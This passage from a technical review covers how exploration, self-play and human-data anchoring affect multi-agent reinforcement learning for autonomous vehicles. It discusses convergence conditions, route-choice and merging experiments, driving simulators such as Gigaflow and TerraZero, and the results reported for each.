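Here $\bar{x}_{ki}$ is the probability that agent $k$ picks action $i$, and $\bar{x}_{-k}$ denotes the other agents' choice probabilities. As the temperature approaches zero, a QRE approaches an ordinary equilibrium.

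At low temperatures, some groups never settle. In one of Hussain and colleagues' examples, three agents form a circle and each has two actions. An agent earns 7 or 8.5 points for choosing differently from the agent before it, and 0 or 1 for matching it. With three agents and only two actions, at least one agent must match the one before it. When that agent switches, the next agent is left matching it and switches too, so the choices cycle indefinitely. At higher temperatures the agents react less sharply, and their choices settled from every starting point.

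### How much exploration guarantees settling

Hussain and colleagues prove that the agents converge to a single QRE if every agent $k$ satisfies

$$T_k > \delta_k\,|\mathcal{N}_k|$$

where $|\mathcal{N}_k|$ is the number of the agent's neighbours, meaning the agents whose actions affect its payoff directly. The influence bound $\delta_k$ is the largest change that one neighbour can cause in the payoff of any of agent $k$'s actions by switching its own action.

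*Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023) sketches the proof for a closely related condition. Payoffs pull each agent towards the best response to its neighbours, so a change in one agent's behaviour disturbs the others. Exploration pulls each agent back towards choosing all its actions equally often, and the strength of this pull depends only on the agent's own temperature. If it outweighs the neighbours' influence, disturbances die out.

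The condition depends on how many neighbours each vehicle has, not on the size of the fleet. A vehicle affected only by the vehicles directly in front of and behind it would need the same temperature in a line of five as in a line of 500. In Hussain and colleagues' simulations, the temperature needed for settling stayed the same as they added agents to a ring, where each has two neighbours, but rose in proportion to the number of agents when every agent affected every other. A crowded merge, where any vehicle can block several others, lies between these two cases.

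This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and learners can settle at temperatures far below the threshold it sets. If every pair of agents plays a zero-sum game, in which one gains exactly what the other loses, any temperature above zero is enough. The theorem also applies only to repeated matrix games, so it doesn't cover vehicles that move through changing situations, see only part of the road and learn with neural networks. Hussain and colleagues identify adding a changing state as a next step.

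### The merging game at different temperatures

In the merging game, A and B are the two plans for who goes first. If one vehicle's partner switches from A to B, that vehicle's payoff for A falls from 10 to −50, so the influence bound is 60. Because each vehicle has one neighbour, the guarantee requires a temperature above 60.

At that temperature, each vehicle picks A and B with the same probability $p$. Action A then pays $10p - 50p + 2(1-2p) = 2 - 44p$ on average, while slowing down always pays 2. The softmax rule gives

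$$\frac{p}{1-2p} = e^{-44p/60}, \qquad p \approx 0.31$$

The plans clash in $2p^2$, or 19%, of merges, compared with 22% if both vehicles chose entirely at random. The guarantee holds only because the vehicles have learned almost nothing. The table gives the QRE at this and lower temperatures, with rounded percentages.

| Temperature | Picks A | Picks B | Slows down | Plans clash | Average payoff |
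|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 31% | 31% | 39% | 19% | −6.3 |
| 30 | 28% | 28% | 43% | 16% | −5.1 |
| 15 | 25% | 25% | 51% | 12% | −3.3 |
| 10 | 58% | 2% | 40% | 2.4% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 78% | under 0.01% | 22% | 0.01% | 6.8 |

The even split between A and B remains stable down to a temperature of about 15, a quarter of the guaranteed level. Below that, small shifts in either vehicle's choices grow. If the mainline vehicle moves one percentage point of its choices from B to A, the ramp vehicle's expected reward rises by 0.6 for A and falls by 0.6 for B. At a temperature of 60, the ramp vehicle shifts its choices by only 0.3 points in response, and the disturbance fades. At a temperature of 10, it shifts by 1.3 points, the mainline vehicle responds with a still larger shift, and both soon favour the same plan. Which plan they favour depends on a chance imbalance at the start, so a mirror-image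 equilibrium with B in the lead is equally possible.

Softmax learners can therefore escape the trap that caught vehicles exploring uniformly. A softmax learner starts to prefer A as soon as it looks slightly better than B, and this preference can grow until A also beats slowing down. But this relies on the exact payoffs in the model. A vehicle learning from its own merges would have to detect an advantage of a fraction of a point among outcomes that range from −50 to 10.

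Because both vehicles receive the same payoff, they would settle somewhere even without the guarantee. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, prove that softmax learners with shared interests settle at any positive temperature, although not always at the same equilibrium. Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*, studied large, randomly generated games. They found that below a critical exploration rate, learners with aligned payoffs ended at different equilibria depending on where they began, while those with opposed payoffs behaved chaotically.

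Chan and colleagues also find that the critical rate rises with the number of players and with the alignment of their payoffs. With many players, it is roughly twice as high when payoffs are identical as in zero-sum games. A cooperative fleet would need more exploration than a competitive one to guarantee a single outcome. With less, it should still settle, but possibly on poor behavior. Endless cycling is a greater risk when each vehicle has its own reward and gains by going first.

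### Lowering the rate, and raising it again

An obvious compromise is to start with a high temperature and lower it as the vehicles learn. Hussain and colleagues propose a way to decide how far to go. At any QRE, they calculate how much each agent could gain by switching to its best action while the others stay as they are:

$$T_k\Big(\max_i \ln \bar{x}_{ki} - \sum_i \bar{x}_{ki}\ln \bar{x}_{ki}\Big)$$

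In the merging game, this gain is 8.3 points at a temperature of 60, where a vehicle would do better by always slowing down, and 1.4 points at a temperature of 5. The scheme repeatedly lowers the temperature of whichever agent has the most to gain, then lets the group settle. It stops when the choice probabilities no longer stay within a narrow band, and keeps the last settled result. Hussain and colleagues tried it on 500 random games with 15 agents in a ring, and it generally brought the agents closer to an ordinary equilibrium.

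The scheme needs a coordinator that can see every agent's choice probabilities, which is easy to arrange in a simulator. It checks only whether the agents have settled and whether any of them could gain by changing its own behavior while the others keep theirs. It would therefore accept two vehicles that both always slow down, since that is also an equilibrium.

Raising exploration temporarily can have permanent effects. Leonardos and Piliouras show this with the Stag Hunt, a standard game in which two agents can cooperate or play safe. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1.5 if both play safe. If only one cooperates, it earns nothing and the other earns 2. Against a partner that acts at random, playing safe earns an average of 1.75 points, while cooperating earns 1.5.

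Leonardos and Piliouras started two learners close to full cooperation, raised their exploration rates, and then brought the rates back to zero. Both learners ended up choosing the safe action, at half the original payoff. A large enough increase by one agent alone causes this. In a different game, where the better joint action was also the safer choice, raising and lowering exploration in the same way moved the learners to the better outcome. They prove that, depending on the game, the gain or loss can be arbitrarily large.

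A team that resumes training a fleet that already cooperates should therefore be careful about increasing exploration. In the merging game, a temperature above 15 would erase the vehicles' shared plan, and they might then settle on the opposite one. This would be harmless if every vehicle switched together, but any vehicle still following the old plan would clash with the rest.

### Noise from partners' experiments

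Unlike the learners in these models, a real vehicle must estimate payoffs from individual trials, and its partners' random actions make those payoffs noisy. If a mainline vehicle has settled on A but picks an action uniformly at random in 10% of merges, the ramp vehicle's payoff from A is usually 10, but it is −50 one time in 30 and 2 one time in 30. The average is 7.7 and the standard deviation is 10.8, so the ramp vehicle needs about 120 merges to reduce the standard error of its estimate to one point. If its partner acted at random in only 1% of merges, it would need about 12.

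More data reduce this noise, but the average stays at 7.7 instead of 10 while the partner explores at that rate. The partner's policy may also change during those 120 merges, so the early ones may no longer reflect its behaviour.

### Ten learning vehicles and two routes

Some of the clearest experiments on vehicles that fail to settle involve route choice. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated 22 drivers who commute between the same two points every day. Traffic on the shorter of two routes must give way to traffic on the longer one where they meet. Each day is one episode, in which a driver picks a route and then learns how long the trip took.

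Psarou and colleagues first had simulated human drivers learn which route to take over 200 days. The drivers could settle on either of two equilibria, with everyone on the short route (53.1 seconds on average) or everyone on the long one (65.9 seconds). The researchers then replaced some of the humans with learning vehicles that tried to minimise their own travel time, while the remaining humans kept to their routes. A single learning vehicle found the best route with every algorithm tested.

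With ten learning vehicles, most algorithms failed. The table shows average travel times after 8,000 days of training (almost 22 years of commuting) for the case where the humans had started on the short route.

| Algorithm | Learning vehicles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent PPO | 57.4 s | 51.2 s |
| Independent PPO | 59.1 s | 55.9 s |
| QMIX | 67.9 s | 66.2 s |
| Independent Q-learning | 68.7 s | 67.9 s |
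| Value decomposition networks | 69.1 s | 67.1 s |
| Multi-agent soft actor-critic | 69.3 s | 70.1 s |
| Independent soft actor-critic | 72.1 s | 71.5 s |

Value decomposition networks are a simpler relative of QMIX, and soft actor-critic is a policy-gradient method with a built-in entropy bonus. Only the two versions of PPO found the short route, and they needed about 6,000 days. With the other five algorithms, the vehicles' choices kept fluctuating around an even split, and everyone's trips took longer than they would have if all 22 drivers had used the slow route. In tests with smaller fleets, independent Q-learning and independent soft actor-critic began to fail with as few as four learning vehicles.

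When the humans had instead settled on the long route, the PPO vehicles learned to join them within about 1,000 days, even though this was the worse habit. Psarou and colleagues also let human drivers change route with a probability of 10%. Both versions of PPO still converged, but, as in the Stag Hunt, the added randomness moved traffic that had started at the good equilibrium to the bad one. Average travel time across all drivers rose from 54.0 to 72.3 seconds with multi-agent PPO.

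Psarou and colleagues argue that vehicles would have to do some of this learning on real streets, because no simulator reproduces human route choice well enough. If so, other road users would have to put up with the disruption during those thousands of days.

### Rewarding vehicles for sparing others delay

In a follow-up, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, changed what the vehicles were trying to achieve. Each vehicle minimised its own travel time plus a charge for the delay it caused:

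$$\text{cost}_j = e_j(u) + \beta \sum_{i \ne j} \tanh\big(e_i(u) - e_i(u^{-j})\big)$$

Here $e_i(u)$ is vehicle $i$'s travel time on that day, and $e_i(u^{-j})$ is its travel time in a second simulation with vehicle $j$ removed. The function tanh limits each term to between −1 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the charge. One version of the charge counted only delay to the other learning vehicles, and another counted delay to everyone.

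The second set of simulations also shows how strongly one vehicle's choice can affect another's travel time. On one simulated day, a vehicle on the short route lost 21 seconds because of one vehicle on the priority route and 9.6 seconds because of another, which had set off after it. The averages at the two human equilibria differ by only 13 seconds. A vehicle that tries the short route on such a day could easily rate it as the slower route.

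Psarou and colleagues trained ten vehicles with multi-agent PPO, a deep version of independent Q-learning, and an upper-confidence-bound rule, which adds a bonus to routes that a vehicle has rarely tried. They tested the policies with exploration switched off. Selfish vehicles averaged 62.0 to 65.7 seconds. Vehicles charged for delaying other learning vehicles averaged 56.8 to 57.9 seconds, and human drivers' times fell from 64–70 seconds to about 51. Some groups came close to the best joint action within about 100 days.

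The charge works this well partly because, on this road network, the route that is best for a vehicle is also best for everyone else. Psarou and colleagues checked all 1,024 joint actions and confirmed that the charge left the equilibrium unchanged. They acknowledge that a vehicle's best route is rarely the best for everyone in real cities. The weight of 200 that they used in most experiments is also extreme, because it makes delaying one other vehicle by three seconds count as much as 199 seconds of a vehicle's own time.

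Such large numbers may change exploration too. The bonus for rarely tried routes has less effect on the vehicle's choices if it stays the same size while the costs grow. The faster settling could then come partly from less exploration and not only from clearer feedback.

The charge for delay to everyone reduced the learning vehicles' total travel time by only 0.4%, and the whole system's by 0.02%, on the road network of the French town of Saint-Arnoult. Ten of the 111 travellers were learning vehicles, and the weight was 0.3.

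Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, tested the idea at larger scale in Ingolstadt, Germany, and Provins, France. In Ingolstadt, selfish routing by 40% of vehicles lengthened other drivers' trips by 1.7%, and a penalty for delay reduced that to 1.1%. The penalty also shortened the learning vehicles' own trips. A heavier penalty could help human drivers further, but it lengthened trips for the learning vehicles and for traffic as a whole.

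The method requires a lot of computation because each learning vehicle needs an extra simulation for every day of training, which comes to four million simulations for 400 vehicles over 10,000 days. Psarou and colleagues therefore also tried charging only the vehicles whose choices affected traffic most, and got similar results with much less computation.

### Larger cities

*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 29 real road networks and tested four algorithms on three of them, with 222 to 1,035 drivers. Learning vehicles replaced 40% of the drivers and trained for 6,000 days. The table gives their average travel times in minutes, from the best of three runs. It also includes two simple alternatives, in which the vehicles either chose routes at random or always took the route that would be fastest on an empty road.

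| Network | Human drivers beforehand | Best learning algorithm | Fastest when empty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Arnoult | 3.15 | 3.12 (QMIX) | 3.01 | 3.58 |
| Provins | 2.80 | 2.92 (independent PPO) | 2.76 | 3.04 |
| Ingolstadt | 4.21 | 4.55 (QMIX) | 4.37 | 4.81 |

QMIX was the only learning algorithm to beat the human drivers, and it did so only in the smallest town, in two of three runs. The empty-road rule beat every learning algorithm on all three networks. Independent Q-learning and multi-agent PPO did little better than random choice. Training QMIX for 20,000 days instead of 6,000 did not help. On the two-route network, multi-agent PPO did best and QMIX failed, so an algorithm's success on one network does not reliably predict its success on another.

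Simultaneous learning sometimes goes better than this. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), vehicles using deep Q-learning replaced about a third of 1,200 drivers in a small Hungarian town and cut their own travel times by up to 5%. One possible reason is that a single vehicle among 1,200 has little influence on any other, whereas on the two-route network one vehicle can delay another by 21 seconds. *Convergence of Multiagent Learning Systems for Traffic control* (Sen and Bhatnagar, 2025) proves that a specific form of Q-learning converges under certain conditions for traffic signals that learn independently.

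### Is exploration to blame?

A lack of varied experience does not easily explain the two-route failures. Ten vehicles with two routes have 1,024 joint actions, so 8,000 days of random choices would cover each about eight times on average. The selfish vehicles in the follow-up remained slow even with exploration switched off, so random actions were not the only reason they did badly.

The presence of other learners clearly matters, because every algorithm succeeded with one learning vehicle. But adding learners has two effects at once, since their policies shift over time and their random actions add noise. Psarou and colleagues' settings hint that the shifting policies played a part. All five algorithms that failed on the two-route network trained on a memory of 1,600 past experiences, while neither version of PPO used one. Old experiences reflect how other vehicles behaved before their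 policies changed, so a vehicle that learns from them may be adapting to traffic that no longer exists. For soft actor-critic, Psarou and colleagues suspect that the problem was the combination of old data and neural networks. They suggest that QMIX and value decomposition networks, which are designed for a shared goal, did not suit vehicles with selfish goals.

None of these route-choice studies varied the exploration rate alone, so their results cannot separate its effect from that of changing policies. A team with its own simulator could separate them by training one vehicle among partners that take random actions as often as usual but no longer learn. If that vehicle still fails to settle, noise from exploration is enough to explain the problem, and lowering the partners' exploration rate is worth trying. If it settles, the partners' changing policies are the more likely cause, and the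 first things to check are how quickly those policies change and how long each vehicle keeps old experience.

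## Choosing where and with whom the vehicles practise

No city would allow thousands of days of trial and error on its streets. In a simulator, vehicles can explore as much as the hardware allows, but they learn only from the simulated roads, vehicles and drivers. A team therefore has to decide how much realism to give up for speed, and what will control the other traffic.

### Fast, photorealistic and replayed traffic

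Abstract simulators store traffic as a list of positions, speeds and lane shapes, and draw no images. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (*TerraZero*, 2026) timed several simulators of this kind on one server-grade graphics processor (GPU), counting one decision by one vehicle as a step. GPUDrive ran 22,000 steps a second, PufferDrive 745,000, and their own simulator, TerraZero, 1.3 million. These rates depend on the set-up. GPUDrive's developers report about a million steps a second when it runs many scenes at once. At TerraZero's speed, the whole training run in Chen and colleagues' merging study would take less than ten seconds.

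Photorealistic simulators such as CARLA draw what a vehicle's cameras would see, which limits them to tens of frames a second. At 50 steps a second, a training run of a trillion steps would take more than 600 years, while one abstract simulator completes a run of that length in ten days. But abstract simulators usually give the simulated vehicle the exact positions of other road users, which a real vehicle has to find with its sensors. The simulated vehicle therefore gets little practice with a pedestrian hidden behind a van or a lane marking that the camera misreads.

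A team can also replay recorded human traffic around one learning vehicle. The recorded drivers follow realistic paths but don't react, so if the learning vehicle brakes to let someone merge, the recorded car behind may drive into it. Recordings also consist mostly of routine driving. To widen the range of situations, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SIMSCALE*, shifted the recorded car by up to 20 metres along the road and two metres sideways, then rendered what its cameras would have seen from there. They compared examples that steered the car back to a path a human had driven with examples in which a planning program searched for the best path. The planner's examples were more exploratory and proved more useful. Adding such simulated scenes raised driving scores by up to 8.6 points on a set of difficult scenes.

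| Practice setting | Speed | What it reproduces | What it leaves unexplored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract simulator | Up to 1.3 million steps a second on one GPU | Road layout and many vehicles reacting to one another | Sensor errors and hidden objects |
| Photorealistic simulator | Tens of frames a second | Camera images | Anything that takes billions of attempts to learn |
| Replayed human traffic | Depends on the simulator | Human paths and speeds | Other drivers' reactions, and events nobody recorded |

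Some teams combine these settings. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) first trained a small "teacher" policy in an abstract simulator. They then trained a camera-based "student" in Gigapixel, a simulator that draws vehicles as plain boxes and runs 50,000 steps a second. The student drove every vehicle, and for each situation it got into, the teacher supplied the path it would have taken itself. Finally, they used pairs of real and simulated pictures to adapt only the part of the student that interprets images. *Pictura* (2026) likewise argues that a few boxes, lanes and lines can be drawn fast enough for this training.

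Rowe and colleagues tested the student in a photorealistic simulator. With one network design, its average driving score was 33.2 after self-play, compared with 20.7 after training on human driving. With a stronger design, the gain was smaller, from 35.7 to 38.5. In the most extreme scenes, the stronger design scored lower after self-play (21.6) than after training on human driving (32.5), so practising in a simulated world made of boxes did not prepare it for every situation.

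### Self-play, step by step

Abstract simulators are fast enough for self-play, in which a policy trains in traffic made up of copies or variants of itself. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* describes a simple version that runs on a single GPU.

The simulator loads 800 recorded street scenes, keeping the roads, the starting positions and the places where the human drivers ended up. One small neural network controls up to 64 vehicles in each scene. Every vehicle observes the road and traffic within 50 metres, and the network assigns a probability to each of 91 combinations of acceleration and steering. The vehicle draws one according to those probabilities, and all the vehicles then move at once. Each earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. The PPO algorithm updates the network from all the vehicles' experience,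 and they all use the new version in the next round. Every two million steps, the simulator loads new scenes.

At first the vehicles act at random and crash constantly. As the network improves, the vehicles gradually face more competent traffic, without anyone having to design harder lessons. After a billion steps, which took a day, 99.8% of vehicles reached their destinations in 10,000 scenes not used in training. About 0.44% collided, which amounts to a collision about every half-hour of driving, since each scene lasts only nine seconds.

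In the merging game, copies trained through self-play can still fall into the trap of learning that slowing down is safest. Self-play only makes attempts easier to run and lets every vehicle learn from the attempts of all the others.

### Variety without random steering

Random actions rarely add up to a manoeuvre, so self-play can instead vary what each vehicle is rewarded for, how it handles and where it starts. Because each change lasts a whole episode, it produces sustained differences in driving.

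In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) randomised all three in a simulator built on a map of Tartu, Estonia. For each vehicle, they drew separate random weights between 0 and 1 for the penalties for colliding, running a red light and leaving the road. A single network receives a vehicle's own weights as input, but not those of the vehicles around it. It therefore learns to drive cautiously or recklessly depending on the weights, and has to cope with neighbours whose driving style it cannot know in advance. For testing, the researchers set the penalties to their maximum.

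This may also help vehicles discover cooperative manoeuvres. In the merging game, a high clash penalty made going first unattractive at any exploration rate. If the penalty varies between vehicles, some will have a reason to go first, and their partners will then practise making room.

Sisask and colleagues checked that the weights changed how vehicles drove. Vehicles with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of pairs include such a vehicle. The weight for leaving the road had less effect. Raising it above about 0.25 made no further difference, so most of its range added no variety.

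Sisask and colleagues also varied handling by giving each vehicle a different grip on the road and multiplying its steering and acceleration by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. The network could not observe these factors, so it had to correct its course as it went. When the researchers moved the policies to CARLA, where vehicles respond in a more complicated way, those trained without the variation in steering and acceleration steered too much or too little and so made no meaningful progress.

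Random starting positions put vehicles in situations they might never reach by driving. Wu and colleagues also place more vehicles in a scene than any recording of it contains.

### Gigaflow: 1.6 billion kilometres of practice

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used this approach on a far larger scale. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by one network with six million parameters. A full training run covers a trillion steps, or 1.6 billion kilometres and 9,500 years of driving. It takes less than ten days on one computer with eight GPUs and, at their price of under $5 per million kilometres, costs less than $8,000.

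Gigaflow has only eight synthetic maps, with 136 kilometres of road in total, and it stretches, skews and flips them at random. Vehicles start at random places and drive to random destinations. The designers wrote no scenarios and used no human driving data. They randomised the reward weights for each vehicle, so that most drive normally, some run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. They also randomised the vehicles' size and handling and added noise to their movements.

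The vehicles learned to merge late. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested them at a bottleneck where an obstruction forced several highway lanes into one:

| Steps of training | Behaviour at the bottleneck |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Vehicles leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | They avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through |
| 5 billion | Merging emerges, but vehicles in the leftmost lane usually fail |
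| 10 billion | Vehicles from the left lane sometimes merge, but not reliably |
| 100 billion | All vehicles get through reliably |

A team that stopped after a billion steps and measured only crashes could have released vehicles that had not learned to merge. The result is also some of the best evidence that more practice can correct overcaution. Only the amount of practice changed, however, so it does not show how random the vehicles' actions need to be.

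After training, the vehicles drove an average of more than three million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents (collisions or leaving the road). American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, and one study of ride-hailing in San Francisco found a crash every 24,800 kilometres. But for this test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced the noise in the vehicles' movements, let them make decisions more often, and set every vehicle's reward weights to put safety first. The result therefore applies to copies of the same cautious driver sharing a road, in a simulator that does not model cameras or other sensors in detail.

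Gigaflow's policy also did well among vehicles that it did not control. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes based on real traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them all and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others occurred because a rule-based vehicle swerved into the policy's vehicle or because the scene began with vehicles already touching. The policy also beat the best earlier systems on three public driving benchmarks without training on any of them.

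### A smaller attempt in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues wanted to use the same approach for a real vehicle in Tartu. In August 2026 they reported on two policies, each trained for eight to ten days on one GPU. The first used a simple network and gathered 630 years of driving experience. The second used a transformer, a slower type of network that relates all the objects in a scene to one another, and gathered 57 years. Both networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The table shows the policies' driving scores, out of 100, on three sets of CARLA routes.

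| Routes | Simple network, 630 years | Transformer, 57 years | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

The amount of practice alone does not explain these results, because the transformer had less than a tenth of the simple network's experience and still completed far more of its routes. Differences in the training maps probably contributed to the gap with Gigaflow, which had trained on variants of CARLA's roads, while the Tartu policies had never encountered them.

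The transformer collided with other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow, and most of its problems were of other kinds. In 17% of scenarios the Tartu policies got stuck, sometimes in a standoff. A policy would pull out to pass the vehicle ahead while another vehicle was coming towards it. Both would brake in time, and then neither would move. In training, the oncoming vehicle would have been another copy of the policy, which might have reversed or made room, but CARLA's rule-based vehicle did neither.

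Some vehicles also learned to run red lights without a penalty. In the simulator, a vehicle lost points for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane leading into the intersection, so these vehicles swung into the oncoming lane and drove around it. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 of the transformer's red-light violations in CARLA and found this behaviour in about 16% of them. The rest arose because the two simulators had different rules for vehicles that had already crossed the line when the light changed. The vehicles had explored well enough to find the action that earned the most reward, but the reward did not penalise every way of running a red light.

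### When copies agree on the wrong rules

Sisask and colleagues also sent pairs of vehicles towards each other at 63 junctions, one on the main road and one behind a give-way line. No pair collided, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the lines from the vehicles, the result changed in only one case. The copies had found their own way to decide who goes first, apparently without using the road markings. A human driver on the main road would expect to have priority. If the vehicle on the side road expects that driver to slow down, the two may follow different plans, which is the bad outcome in the merging game.

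Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, attribute such conventions to the reward. Vehicles rewarded only for arriving safely can earn the reward by driving in many ways, and nothing favours the human way. The vehicles they trained by self-play alone drove very fast and through narrow gaps, finishing a scene in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for vehicles trained with some human data.

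Training with recorded humans instead of copies solves only part of the problem. Cornelisse and colleagues found that vehicles trained this way caused a collision in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with replayed humans, but 0.8–1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves. These vehicles had never practised with a partner that reacted. A fleet in mixed traffic needs to handle both, because its vehicles will meet one another as well as human drivers.

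### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues kept self-play and added a small amount of human driving as an anchor. They first trained a network to imitate the recorded drivers, then froze it. During self-play, they penalised the learning policy for moving away from this imitation. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

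$$D_{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a \tau(a\mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}$$

Here $o$ is what the vehicle observes, $\tau$ is the imitation policy and $\pi$ is the policy being trained. The table gives results from 10,000 unseen scenes. SMART, in the last row, is a much larger model that learned mainly by imitation.

| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions with replayed humans | Off-road with replayed humans | Collisions among copies |
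|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data helped little. However, the vehicles also left the road more than twice as often, so the combined rate of collisions and road departures fell only from 2.7% to 2.1%.

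The anchored vehicles' remaining collisions were milder. Of their at-fault collisions, 2% changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely, compared with 23% without the anchor. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the anchored vehicles still caused a collision 2.1–2.8% of the time, though some of these collisions were almost impossible to avoid because a replayed driver cut in abruptly.

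*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger anchor, a large model that was trained on recorded human traffic and takes the entire scene as input. At each step, the vehicles earned extra reward for actions that were likely for a human according to the model, and a KL penalty was applied as well. On a benchmark that compares simulated driving with recordings, realism rose from 0.710 for plain self-play to 0.741. In the best of several attempts, the vehicles' average distance from where the human had been fell from 12.7 metres to 4.1. Safety hardly improved, with a collision rate of 3.8% for plain self-play and 3.6% with the anchor in Wu and colleagues' comparison.

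The form of the penalty affects how freely vehicles can explore. Cornelisse and colleagues put the human probabilities first in the formula, so the penalty grows without limit as the policy gives up something that humans often do, but rises only slightly when the policy tries something new. Chang and colleagues put the learning policy's probabilities first, which heavily penalises actions that humans almost never take. Suppose that humans choose a manoeuvre once in 1,000 times, and the policy chooses it half the time while keeping its other actions in human proportions. The penalty is about 0.7 with the human probabilities first and about 2.8 with the policy's first. A team that wants vehicles to discover cooperative manoeuvres that humans rarely use should therefore prefer the first form, or reduce the weight of the second.

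### Practising on the map of the target city

A policy trained on human driving in one city can drive poorly in another. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a policy to imitate drivers in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its destination in only 42% of scenes and left the road in 36%.

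Their method, NOMAD, continues training by self-play on a map of Singapore, with the Boston policy as the anchor. It uses the city's speed limits and approximate traffic density but no recordings of its drivers. After a billion steps, which took 72 GPU-hours, the vehicles succeeded in about 90% of scenes. They left the road in 0.9% and collided in 0.7%, down from 3.9%. Realism rose from 0.68 to about 0.77. A policy that imitated drivers in 3,200 scenes from Singapore succeeded only 55% of the time.

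Wang and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered. Self-play on the map of Boston helped much less in Singapore than self-play on the map of Singapore, so extra practice did not make up for practising on the wrong city's roads. When the vehicles practised in Singapore without the Boston anchor, they succeeded almost every time but accelerated and turned less like humans.

All the vehicles in the main tests ran the same policy, so the 90% figure does not show how well they would drive among Singapore's drivers. A map shows which side of the road to use, but not when local drivers expect others to yield. Wang and colleagues list driving culture among the method's limitations.

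### The case against human data

Wu and colleagues argue that anchoring a policy to recorded human driving stops self-play from exploring freely beyond it. Results from teams that do use human data partly support this. Anchored vehicles left the road more often in Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, and an anchor made from only ten minutes of driving reduced the share of scenes that copies of the policy completed safely from 96.7% to 94.1%. In Singapore, the vehicles without an anchor had the highest success rate.

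TerraZero takes only its maps from recorded data. It trains the vehicles among assertive and cautious rule-based drivers, pedestrians and obstacles, so that they don't learn conventions that work only with copies of themselves. It also randomises rewards and vehicle handling. The table compares the resulting policy with plain self-play and with Chang and colleagues' anchored version.

| Training | Human driving data | Realism, vehicles | Collisions, vehicles | Realism, pedestrians and cyclists |
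|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | None | 0.710 | 3.8% | 0.648 |
| Chang and colleagues | Reference model | 0.741 | 3.6% | 0.729 |
| Wu and colleagues | None | 0.740 | 0.6% | 0.688 |

TerraZero's vehicles were as realistic as those of Chang and colleagues' anchored policy and collided far less often, but its pedestrians and cyclists were less realistic. TerraZero's policy trained on 32 GPUs and the anchored policy on one, and their simulators and training traffic also differed, so the comparison does not show how human data would have changed TerraZero's results.

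These results show that human data is not the only way to keep self-play from producing strange driving. Training with varied partners can prevent much of it if a team has enough computing power and can describe the kinds of road user its vehicles will meet. A team with one GPU, or one that cannot say in advance how local drivers behave, would benefit more from half an hour of recordings of human driving. If it worries that the anchor will restrict exploration, it can train with and without it and compare how the resulting vehicles drive among copies of themselves and among replayed humans.

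### Making rare hazards common

As vehicles improve, they have fewer near misses to learn from. One remedy is to learn more from those that occur. Gigaflow estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and discards up to 80% of its experience, namely the part where the outcome held no surprise. TerraZero instead draws stretches of driving for each update with a probability that depends on the total surprise in them:

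$$p_i \propto \Big(\sum_t |A_{i,t}|\Big)^{\alpha}$$

Here $A_{i,t}$ is the surprise at moment $t$ of stretch $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method favours surprising stretches. A correction then gives less weight to stretches that the method picks more often than it would at random.

Such selection can help only with hazards that the simulator already produces. If one decision in 10,000 involves a dangerous cut-in, discarding 80% of the routine experience raises that share to about one in 2,000.

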